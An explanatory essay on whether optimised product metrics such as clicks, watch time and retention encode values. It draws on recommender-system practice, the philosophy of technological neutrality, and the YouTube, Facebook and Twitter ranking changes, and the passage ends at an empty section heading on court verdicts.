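# Do Optimised Product Metrics Encode Values About User Behaviour?

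## What is a product metric, and how does a product optimise one?

A product metric is a number that a company computes from what its users do and uses to judge or automatically tune its product. A news site may count clicks on headlines, a video service may count the minutes people watch, and a shop may measure the share of visitors who buy. Companies optimise these metrics in two main ways. They test changes on samples of users and keep the changes that improve the metric, and they build software that picks, for each person, the items most likely to produce the behaviour they count. People disagree about whether a company can pursue more clicks or more time spent without favouring some ways of behaving over others.

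Researchers have studied the question mostly in recommender systems, the software that selects and orders items for each user on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Spotify. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often has no query to respond to, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The standard for choosing one item over another then has to come from somewhere other than the user's request.

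### What the common metrics count

Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. The click-through rate is the share of an item's showings that lead to a click. If a site displays a headline 1,000 times and gets 30 clicks, the rate is 3%. Retention is whether users come back, and companies often track it as the number of people active each day. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) draw on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They describe engagement as something a user does to an item, whereas retention reflects the user's choice to open the product at all.

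An objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to maximise. A proxy is a measure used in place of something one cares about but cannot measure directly. Most product metrics are proxies. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) explains that using click-through rate assumes more clicks mean more relevant recommendations, yet a click cannot show whether the reader liked the article. A higher click-through rate on recommendations may not even mean more clicks overall. In one test at Google News, better recommendations drew more clicks but took them from other parts of the page, so the site's total did not rise. Jannach and Jugovac also note that subscription businesses often treat engagement as a proxy for retention, which matters to them because subscribers who stay keep paying.

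Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Researchers usually measure it with survey questions about mood and life satisfaction, and click logs do not record it.

Records and answers can also differ about what a person prefers. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, while a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. Someone who opens celebrity gossip every evening but says in a survey that she would like to see less of it reveals one preference and states another. Recommender engineers similarly distinguish explicit feedback (ratings) from implicit feedback (behaviour), and Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, warn that implicit feedback is often noisier. A purchase appears in the data as a 1 even if the buyer hated the product. Most such datasets cannot record dislike, because each value is either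 1 or missing.

### How experiments decide what ships

The claim that a platform "maximises" a number can mean four different things, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The number may be a goal for the whole company, such as daily active users. It may be a team's goal over six to twelve months, which the team checks against a holdout group of users who never received its new features. It may be the figure that decides whether a single change ships after a test of a week or two. Or it may be a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click. These numbers can differ within one firm, which might have daily active users as its stated goal but test for clicks and rank by predicted likes.

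Companies usually decide on a single change with an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares a metric. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the change caused it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) contains a standard case, in which the metric is conversion, the share of users who buy. The "lift" is the new version's conversion rate divided by the old version's, minus one. If 4.0% of users buy from the current page and 4.1% from the new one, the lift is 2.5%. The company launches the new page if the data are strong enough to reject a lift of zero or less. Analysts can spoil such a test by checking the results every day and stopping the first time they look good, or by choosing the metric after they have seen the results.

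*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests comparing a new feed-ranking model with the existing one. Under the new model, members spent 2.10% more time and produced 3.52% more likes, comments or reshares. The model went on to serve most of the feed's traffic.

Large platforms run so many tests that even small gains like these can add up. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the knowledge of 26 specialists, most of them from online platforms, estimates that a platform with over ten million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. A mature product is largely the result of years of selecting changes this way.

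Companies care most about outcomes over quarters and years, which such a short test cannot observe, so they extrapolate. Sigerson and colleagues use the example of predicting how a ranking change will affect daily active users in six months from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. Choosing a short-run proxy is difficult. A company's main long-run metric, its "north star", often barely moves during a brief test, and *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that proxies that are more sensitive in the short term tend to be worse at detecting movement in the north star. Still, extrapolation works reasonably well for the company's purposes. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. That agreement concerns the company's own metrics, so it is not evidence about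 how users fare.

Companies usually judge a launch by guardrail metrics as well as a primary metric. A change must not worsen a guardrail metric beyond a set limit. Some of this checking is now automated. *AgentX* (2026) describes a design in which AI agents improve a recommender system. One agent monitors each running test, and if a test covers two platforms, a guardrail violation on either one blocks the change.

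In *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) at Meta propose a rule for how much harm to accept from a change that ought to leave the metric alone, such as a code migration. They multiply the chance that the change harms the metric by the average size of the harm when it occurs. A change with a 40% chance of lowering the metric, by 2% on average if it does, has an expected loss of 0.8%. On 17 past experiments, a limit of 1% reproduced every decision of an expert committee, which had launched 14 changes and stopped 3. The experts also settled on 0.3% as the level at which a change should go to review, so the change in the example would be reviewed. By setting the limit, the company decides how much of the metric it will give up for cheaper or tidier engineering. People still have some discretion. The specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that estimated effects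 are one of several inputs to a launch decision.

### How a ranking model orders a feed

An A/B test evaluates one product change at a time, whereas a ranking model chooses what to show whenever somebody opens the app. Castells and Jannach define the ranking model's task in general terms as recommending to a user *u* the item *i* for which *f*(*u*, *i*) is largest, where *f* is a "utility function" that assigns a number to each user-item pair. The definition doesn't specify what *f* measures. Early systems used the star rating that the user would probably give, but *f* could equally include the provider's profit.

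On social media, the core of *f* is usually a weighted sum of predicted actions. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) found this structure in all the major news and social media recommenders for which information is public. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), X, formerly Twitter, kept this structure in the code it released in January 2026.

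The system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring everything on the platform would take too long. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook collects the eligible posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 posts, including some from accounts the user does not follow.

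Machine-learning models then estimate the probability that the user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train the models on past engagement, with accurate prediction as the only goal. Facebook also predicts less obvious behaviour, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, or how long they will stay on an outside website after following a link.

The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that fixes how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

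score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of action, and each w is that action's weight. Finally, the system sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score.

An invented example with two posts and two actions shows what the weights do. The weight on a like stays at 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with comment weight 1 | Score with comment weight 15 |
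|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80 |

Post A ranks first when likes and comments have equal weight, but post B ranks first when a comment counts as much as fifteen likes. The order flips at a comment weight of 3.75, where both posts score 0.2375. Over 1,000 showings, A would get 200 likes and 10 comments, and B would get 50 likes and 50 comments. Putting B first therefore loses 150 likes and gains 40 comments, which raises the total score only if a comment counts for more than 150/40 = 3.75 likes.

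The users, posts and predictions are the same in both cases. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts of how people will react, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

Real formulas are longer. Actions that signal disapproval get negative weights, and Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Platforms add terms that penalise probable spam or low-quality news, and after sorting they usually adjust the order so that one author or topic does not fill the screen. The weights also change, because the meaning of an action depends on the design. If designers make the like button bigger, more people press it, and a like becomes a weaker sign of value.

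Some companies try to use an algorithm to find the weights that best serve a larger goal such as retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do this. Finding the weights by experiment would require many large, long trials, and a company can explore only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful, but they mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

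### Why companies use behaviour at all

Since clicks are such a doubtful guide, asking people seems the obvious alternative, and the field started there. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts how GroupLens, a 1990s recommender for the online discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and how Netflix relied on star ratings. Getting people to rate every post or film proved difficult, so designers turned to what they could observe without asking.

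Behaviour is useful as a metric mainly because it can be recorded at once and tied to a particular item. A company may want revenue, or contented users who return, but neither goal helps a program choose one post for one person at this moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* says that engagement became the core of nearly every social media recommender because the system gets feedback on each post it shows. Behaviour also produces a lot of data. A person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them, leaves records on more than half a million videos. The company pays little for this data because people generate it by using the product.

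Surveys do not supply enough data. People who see too many stop replying, and some kinds of people answer more readily than others. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey about how well a video matches the viewer's interests, shown in a random share of viewing sessions on Facebook's video service. It yields thousands of answers a day, but Meta still calls the data "extremely sparse". A model has to predict how everyone else would answer, which is hard. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

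*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also from Meta, describes clicks and likes as often noisy and sparse too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts a recommender shows them, so the 20% chance of a like in the example above is higher than usual. For nearly every post, a platform has weaker evidence, such as how long someone spent on it and whether they scrolled past. An advantage of surveys is that a company can question a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the likes and comments.

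Another risk of relying on a proxy is that once people use a measure as a goal, its meaning changes and it may no longer track what it stood for. Partnership on AI and many others call this Goodhart's law. For example, clicks on a headline are a fair sign of interest until publishers and ranking systems start optimising for them, and then clickbait attracts clicks without giving readers anything they value.

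## What would it mean for a metric to be value-neutral?

People who call a metric "value-laden" can mean at least three things, and proving one often doesn't prove another. A video service that decides to maximise the minutes people watch can illustrate the differences.

A critic may mean that the company had to judge what is worth pursuing in order to pick this target. That makes the metric value-laden by choice. The claim is true because facts alone can't determine what a company should maximise. Even if the service knew exactly how longer viewing affects its revenue and its customers' sleep, it would still have to decide how much it cares about each. But the claim is equally true of a farmer who aims for more wheat per hectare. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson treats it as common ground in the debate that values shape which problems engineers take on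 and which commercial aims a company has. The disagreement is about whether values enter anywhere else.

Trade-offs are one such place. A metric is value-laden by trade-off if its formula settles how much of one good is worth giving up for another, which anyone who can read the formula can check. If a feed counts a comment as worth fifteen likes, the company will give up many likes for a few comments. A metric is not value-laden in this way if its formula contains only one quantity, or if evidence determines the relative weights. For example, if engineers weight likes and comments purely to predict who will still use the product in a year, the weights are estimates that can be right or wrong, and the value judgement lies in the decision to pursue retention.

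Finally, a metric is value-laden by effect if optimising it favours some behaviour or way of living, whatever anyone intended. Researchers can test this only by comparing what people do under the optimised product with what they do under some alternative. If people watched, posted and spent their evenings the same way under both, the claim would be false for that product. The answer may depend on the alternative, and no alternative is neutral. A chronological feed, for example, gives more space to accounts that post often.

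### Are metrics just tools?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that technology in general is value-neutral, because people have values and artefacts don't. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs the argument this way: if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, we could find them by examining it, but we can't.

Pitt's main target is a story about the overpasses on Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly made them too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt asks where in the blueprint the racism is. The drawing gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks either as a value. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain. A football stadium may mean prestige to a university's president and a step towards a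 professional career to the players.

This applies easily to metrics. A ranking formula is a list of numbers. The same count of minutes watched can help a university find where students abandon a recorded lecture or help a company sell more advertising. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry making the point about software: "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Fry's example is GPS, which engineers invented to launch nuclear missiles and which now helps deliver pizzas.

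Whether a metric can be value-neutral depends largely on what a value is. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Miller objects that this definition comes close to assuming neutrality, since numbers can't endorse anything. Miller instead defines a value as any basis for ranking states of affairs by how much people desire them or by how things ought to be. On that definition, a bare count of minutes is still not a value, but engineers who build a system to maximise minutes are ranking outcomes with more minutes above those with fewer.

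Heyndels adds that Pitt finds no values in the blueprint because he looks only for physical properties. Describing an artefact properly requires mentioning what it is for, and that purpose is evidence about the values behind it. Because Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, a single possible counterexample refutes it, and an opponent can still agree that hammers are neutral.

Miller takes the example of a sea dike from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. A dike protects people from floods, and that function is hard to separate from the value of safety, whereas a knife cuts for whatever purpose its owner chooses. A number on a dashboard resembles the knife, since it changes nothing until somebody acts on it. An objective is closer to the dike, because engineers write it to describe what they want the system to bring about. Pitt's argument for value-neutrality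 therefore applies much better to counting than to optimising.

Identifying the value in a particular formula is harder. Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a likely share counts for plus 10 and likely clickbait for minus 10. The clickbait penalty fails Miller's test, even though it looks like a judgement about what people ought to read, because the company could reasonably justify it by saying that clickbait drives customers away. This doesn't prove that the penalty is neutral, because Miller offers only a sufficient condition for embodying a value. To judge whether it is neutral, we would need to know why the company added it.

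### The argument from deference

Defenders of engagement have a better argument than Pitt's, and it applies to engagement specifically. People want different things, and no company is well placed to say what each person should want. If a company ranks by engagement, each person's choices shape their own feed. Someone who watches chess gets more chess, someone who skips politics gets less politics, and the company applies the same rule to everybody. On this view, the company doesn't impose a taste on anyone, unlike an editor who fills the feed with documentaries.

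Milo Phillips-Brown's *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) discusses an argument along these lines about search engines, by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann. Critics had faulted Google both for showing antisemitic sites to American users and for not showing them to German users. Some people want to read such sites and others don't. Grimmelmann holds that helping people find what they want is a profound social good, and that telling them what they *should* see seriously intrudes on their autonomy.

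### Neutrality relative to an aim

Whether deference makes a system neutral depends on what neutrality requires. Phillips-Brown works out what it requires of search engines, then extends the answer to algorithms generally. He opens with Foundem, a British price-comparison site that fell from Google's top three results to positions in the 70s after Google changed its search algorithm in June 2006. Foundem's founders later started a campaign for "search neutrality".

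On Phillips-Brown's account, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. By "aim" Phillips-Brown means what a thing of that kind is for, which may differ from what its owner hopes to gain. A search engine is for finding relevant pages, even if a company runs it for profit, so it is not neutral if the company ranks its own products above more relevant pages. Similarly, a tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local attractions is not neutral if the guide takes them to shops that pay a commission. A photocopier that will not copy banknotes is not neutral either, though few people would object to it.

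Phillips-Brown then argues that no search engine can be neutral in this sense, because relevance has several dimensions. A page may be directly about the topic, cover the best-known examples, cover similar things, or contain more information. Suppose a search for "hurricane" returns two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form, but it discusses an obscure hurricane and strays into forest fires. The other is brief, but it covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. Each is more relevant in some respects. Ranking them by overall relevance requires weighing these respects against one another, and no correct weighting follows from the idea of relevance, so whoever ranks the pages has to bring in some other value.

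Feeds have the same structure. In the earlier example, post A was more likely to get a like and post B a comment, and the aim of "engagement" does not determine which should rank first. A post more likely than both to get each kind of response would rank first under any positive weights, so the problem arises only for some pairs, which is all Phillips-Brown claims. He also acknowledges that some philosophers dispute the premise that having several dimensions makes things incomparable. If they are right, there may be a correct relative weight for likes and comments, but a company would still have to find it.

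Phillips-Brown accepts that a user's purpose can sometimes completely settle the weighting. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. Someone with Sutton's interests who types in the priest's question wants pages about risks and takings, while someone like the priest wants pages about Sutton's character. But a child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity has no purpose that determines how much fame should count against detail. People who open a feed often have no such purpose either, since they have not typed a query.

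Another proposal is to choose at random, but a random draw can be neutral in more than one way. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the editors draw among the candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, and a Republican gets the interview two times out of three. If they draw a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The editors have to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties. A feed designer would face the same decision. If a user follows one account that posts nine times a day and another that posts once, a random draw among posts picks the busy account 90% of the time, while a random draw among accounts picks it half the time.

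Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways outside values can affect a system, and does not conclude that all systems are equally compromised. Outside values *override* an aim such as relevance when they lead the operator to rank a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the European Union found that Google had done for its own shopping service. They *supplement* the aim when they decide the order of pages that relevance leaves incomparable. For instance, a search engine might rank pages that dissuade people from suicide above pages about methods when neither is more relevant overall. Operators can avoid overriding relevance but not supplementing it, so it is reasonable to ask which outside values supplement it, but pointless to complain that any do.

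Overriding relevance is sometimes right, as when a search engine never returns images of child abuse, even to a person who wants them. Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a "red herring", neither good nor bad in itself. A company accused of harm gains little by answering that it was neutral.

A company can still achieve what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality, which means keeping out values of one kind. Google, for example, could exclude political values from its rankings. But if its engineers give a lot of weight to how well known a topic is, a small party struggling for attention will rank low and stay obscure. Phillips-Brown thinks this party has a legitimate complaint, because the engineers could just as well have chosen other weights. A party whose pages are less relevant under every weighting has no such complaint.

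### A target with only one dimension

The argument about weighting applies only to aims with more than one dimension, and some product metrics, such as minutes watched, have only one. If a model predicts that someone will watch a cookery video for six minutes and a video about a celebrity divorce for seven, the divorce video ranks first without any weighing. A company-wide total does count one person's minute as equal to another's, but that is part of the target, so there is nothing left to decide once the company has adopted it. By Phillips-Brown's definition, a system whose aim was minutes watched could be perfectly neutral.

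Minutes watched involves no value-laden trade-off, but adopting it as the aim is a value judgement, and it may also be value-laden in its effects. Phillips-Brown's account takes a system's aim as given, but he notes in a footnote that the aim itself may not be neutral, because building algorithms around it may advantage some groups, ideologies or ways of life without anyone intending it.

A company could make any system neutral in this way by declaring that whatever it maximises is the aim. Phillips-Brown rules that out for search engines, since on his account the aim comes from the kind of product and not from its owner. The aim of a recommender is less settled. Brown quotes one description of recommenders as helping people find items of interest when there is too much to look through. If that is right, minutes watched is only a proxy for interest. If a company puts the divorce first because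 it holds attention longer, even though the cookery video interests this viewer more, the company is letting an outside value override the aim.

### Values inside the model

Once a company has settled on minutes, its engineers still have to build a model that predicts them. Johnson argues that machine learning can't meet the "value-free ideal" from the philosophy of science, although many people would expect this step to be value-free. The ideal is that scientists should choose between hypotheses only on grounds such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, and leave out ethics and politics. Feminist philosophers first developed Johnson's reasons as arguments about science.

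One reason is that predictions can be wrong, and how much error to accept depends on the consequences. An accuracy of 70% can be enough for a program that detects human shapes to switch on office lights, but not for one that helps a car avoid pedestrians. An engineer can't determine from the training data how accurate is accurate enough. The same goes for the loss function, the formula that measures how bad each mistake is, because the real losses it should approximate are of many kinds.

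Johnson also doubts that grounds like simplicity are free of social content. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should. Johnson blames a preference for simple assumptions in a setting where men counted as the standard case. A recommender could go wrong in a similar way. A small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments, so a model with a low average error may be accurate mainly for those users.

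Defenders of the ideal can respond that the model should produce only probabilities and leave the decisions to people. For example, American judges use a program called COMPAS that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. On this view, the score could be value-free, and the judge would supply the values. The philosopher Richard Rudner anticipated this response in 1953, arguing that anyone who states a probability already accepts a hypothesis about how likely something is, and that hypothesis may be wrong. Defenders deny that stating a probability means accepting anything. Johnson answers that even if this narrow ideal can be defended, machine learning that kept to it would have implausibly little use.

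Feeds illustrate Johnson's answer. A forecast that someone has a 20% chance of liking a post may be about as value-free as a weather forecast, but a company that runs a feed also uses these forecasts to rank posts, without a person reviewing each decision. Still, Johnson's argument matters more for some parts of a ranking system than for others. An error of half a minute in someone's predicted viewing time does little harm, but the designers of a classifier for low-quality news have to decide how many honest articles they are willing to demote to catch a false one.

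### What do feeds already favour?

In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues argue that feed algorithms already embed values because they encode notions of which content and behaviour are good. The values they find mostly concern the individual user: personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Likes record one person's reaction to a post, and metrics such as daily active users also measure what individuals do. Bernstein and colleagues want platforms to add values that concern whole societies, such as support for democracy.

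Bernstein and colleagues argue persuasively that the usual metrics leave society out, but "enjoyment" may not be the right name for what those metrics favour. They report that Americans value positive emotions over negative ones but are more easily influenced by other people's posts that express anger, disgust or fear. A furious comment also adds as much to a count of comments as a delighted one. Designers aiming for enjoyment may therefore build a feed that favours agitation, and the metric would then be value-laden by effect in a way that nobody chose.

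### Which choices, and whose?

That possibility is a problem for the deference argument, which works only if behaviour shows what a person wants. Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. This person may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may merely have caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two, or may think it a waste of time and prefer the one they skipped or something different from both. They may have hated it and watched anyway, or they may not have watched at all because their spouse had started talking. A system that has only the twelve seconds to go on can't distinguish these cases.

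Brown draws here on two older ideas. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone do not reveal preferences. Nobody can tell by watching a smoker light up whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Brown argues that clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of second-order desires, so a system that relies on them will often frustrate what people want on reflection.

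It is hard for a metric to be neutral when a user's own choices conflict. Someone may watch gambling clips at midnight and press "show me fewer of these" the next morning. Both are that person's own acts, so respecting the user's choices does not settle which one the company should follow. Researchers have modelled such conflicts formally. If the company ranks clips by viewing time, it favours the midnight choice, which was itself limited to clips the company had put on the screen.

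Engagement metrics also leave out the interests of people who are not users. If a false rumour about a shopkeeper attracts thousands of clicks, the metric does not include the shopkeeper's loss. If the shopkeeper then opens the app to see what people are saying, that visit counts as more engagement. Bernstein and colleagues warn that too much attention to individual experience can lead to silencing, marginalisation and threats to democracy, and these harms fall partly on people who do not use the product.

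A neutralist can accept much of this and reply that the alternatives are worse. Somebody has to write the survey question, and somebody has to decide that what a user asks for in the morning outranks what they watch at midnight. People may give survey answers that sound respectable. A company that overrides its users' behaviour in the name of their deeper wishes can easily substitute its own, which is what Grimmelmann feared. A telephone company doesn't ask the neighbours whether they approve of a call, and the neutralist may say that protecting outsiders is a job for the law.

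Recommendations based on users' behaviour also benefit some people. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown considers this a real benefit, but warns that people usually can't tell why something was recommended and may draw false conclusions about themselves. Bernstein and colleagues consider it an open question whether maximising individual agency and experience helps or harms society. Recommenders can bring members of a marginalised group together, but they can also help harassers gain visibility.

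These are good reasons to use engagement, but they rest on autonomy and a distrust of paternalism, which are themselves values. Someone who relies on them can no longer claim that the company imposes nothing. The neutralist can still claim local neutrality, meaning that the company applies one rule to all its users and takes no side between political parties or tastes. That may well be true, but it would not answer a maker of slow documentaries who complains that the company could have picked a different target, and that people would have seen the films under most of the alternatives.

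## What have companies chosen to maximise, and how have courts judged the choice?

The maker of slow documentaries is right that a company can pick a different target, because several large platforms have done so. Those changes are useful evidence about whether metrics are neutral, since they show which alternatives a company considered, the reason it gave for its choice, and what happened to the same product under a new objective.

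### YouTube's switch to watch time

YouTube's recommender originally favoured videos people were likely to click. A view counted the same whether someone watched to the end or left after five seconds, so uploaders could do well with a misleading title or thumbnail. In 2012 YouTube switched to maximising watch time. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who led the work on recommendations. The economist Tom Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that the switch reduced clicks in the short term but increased retention in the long term.

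Goodrow explained the reasoning in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Suppose someone searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it precisely in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not learn how by the end. Goodrow wanted YouTube to favour the longer one, arguing that a person who watches seven minutes of a long video is happier than one who watches all of a short one. Colleagues from Google's search engine disagreed strongly.

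Goodrow's premise is a factual claim about happiness that counting minutes can't test. It may be true of someone looking for entertainment, but it is false of someone whose wedding starts in fifteen minutes. YouTube's managers still set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016. The formula counted only minutes, so it contained no trade-off. But switching to it replaced a target that rewarded attractive titles with one that rewarded holding attention, and people watched different videos as a result.

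### Facebook's points for social interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passively watching videos and reading news. He cited research linking such interaction to wellbeing and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021 suggest another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

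The new objective was a points system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth thirty, whether it was kind or furious. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, so a friend's comment counted for more than a stranger's.

Facebook's changes to the weight of the angry emoji show how much discretion the company had. According to documents that the *Washington Post* reported on in October 2021, Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and some staff warned early on that this could favour controversial posts. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company reduced the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, then to one and a half, and in September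 2020 to zero. After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall, which suggests that the earlier weight had gained the company very little.

The *Journal*'s documents also describe complaints from people who depended on the feed. Jonah Peretti, the head of the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, citing as an example a BuzzFeed article about things white people are guilty of saying. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its own posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Both accounts come from interested parties. Facebook responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

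Facebook staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts that its system expected long chains of people to reshare, because such posts were more often false or inflammatory. Facebook made this change for political and health content. An internal note from April 2020 on a meeting with Zuckerberg records that the company would not extend the change more widely if that meant a material loss in its metric, meaningful social interactions. The company was knowingly deciding how much of that metric to give up for a feed with less misinformation, which is a value judgement on any account.

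### The weights that Twitter published

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code, including the weights it then gave to different predicted actions.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Asking to see less of this, or blocking or muting the author | −74 | −148 |
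| Reporting the post | −369 | −738 |

Twitter weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like. It explained that some actions are much rarer than others, and that engineers had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score. If people like posts 27 times as often as they reply, these weights make likes and replies matter equally overall, so the ratio alone does not show that Twitter thought a reply 27 times as good as a like. Engineers later adjusted the weights to improve the platform's broader metrics.

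This explanation makes the numbers less arbitrary, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Equal contribution is itself a choice that the data doesn't require. The formula would still rank a post above a rival if it gained one more reply, even if it was certain to get 20 fewer likes. If engineers made the later adjustments purely to raise a broader metric, however, the value judgement lies mainly in the choice of that metric.

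In 2021 the *New York Times* reported on an internal TikTok document that described a ranking score built from predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time. According to the document, the company's ultimate goal was to gain more daily active users, which it pursued by increasing retention and time spent.

Companies now often describe their goals in more ambitious terms. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in January 2025 that its goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", which would exclude time that people wish they had spent differently. The code that X released a year later still ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. Such a system can detect regret only indirectly, for example when a user mutes an account. Meta and YouTube supplement behavioural data with surveys, but Facebook still describes its feed mainly in terms of predicting what each user will do with a post.

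### Why retention matters more than engagement

Cunningham, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues that company leaders care most about long-run retention and do not value engagement for its own sake. They would give up a substantial amount of engagement for better retention, and would accept fewer daily users this month if they were confident of having more next year.

Cunningham offers some public evidence for this. Most listed platforms report one non-financial number in their quarterly results, the number of active users, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company puts engagement or retention first, because most ranking changes move both in the same direction. Managers often give teams engagement targets because engagement is easier to measure. In companies' experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically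 have 1% to 9% more active days in the long run than users with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10% more time.

Maximising engagement and maximising retention conflict over low-quality posts. People click on misleading headlines and scams and are then disappointed. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by how they look, which would fill shops with beautiful apples that taste of nothing. Facebook found that demoting such posts, including those with headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, reduced engagement but in most cases increased long-run retention. A company that cares only about retention therefore has a reason to penalise clickbait.

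Cunningham describes hate speech, nudity and hyper-partisan politics as "sensitive" content, and reports that it is often both engaging and good for retention, so demoting it often loses the company users. When platforms asked users about such content, they were often less hostile to it than the platforms had expected. Companies demote it anyway, and often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, though the effect of sensitive content on retention is typically closer to 0.1% or less. Their reasons are partly commercial, since advertisers, app stores and regulators object to it, and partly moral, but in either case they are not simply maximising retention.

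Companies are reluctant to admit that they make judgements about content. After critics accused Facebook in 2016 of using human judgement to choose its "trending" topics, the company shut down many projects that relied on it and replaced them with automatic systems. In 2020, according to Cunningham, Facebook told engineers on the news feed to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to what users prefer. Platforms also prefer to demote hateful content indirectly. They may penalise a sharing pattern common among hateful posts, although it would be more efficient to use the pattern to help identify hateful posts. A feed can look more neutral than it is, because its designers have expressed their judgements about content as statements about behaviour.

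Much of this is an insider's testimony, and Cunningham's figures are ranges drawn from experiments that companies mostly kept private. But it fits the documented cases, in which YouTube accepted fewer clicks and Facebook less time spent, and both expected the change to help them keep users.

### The verdicts of March 2026

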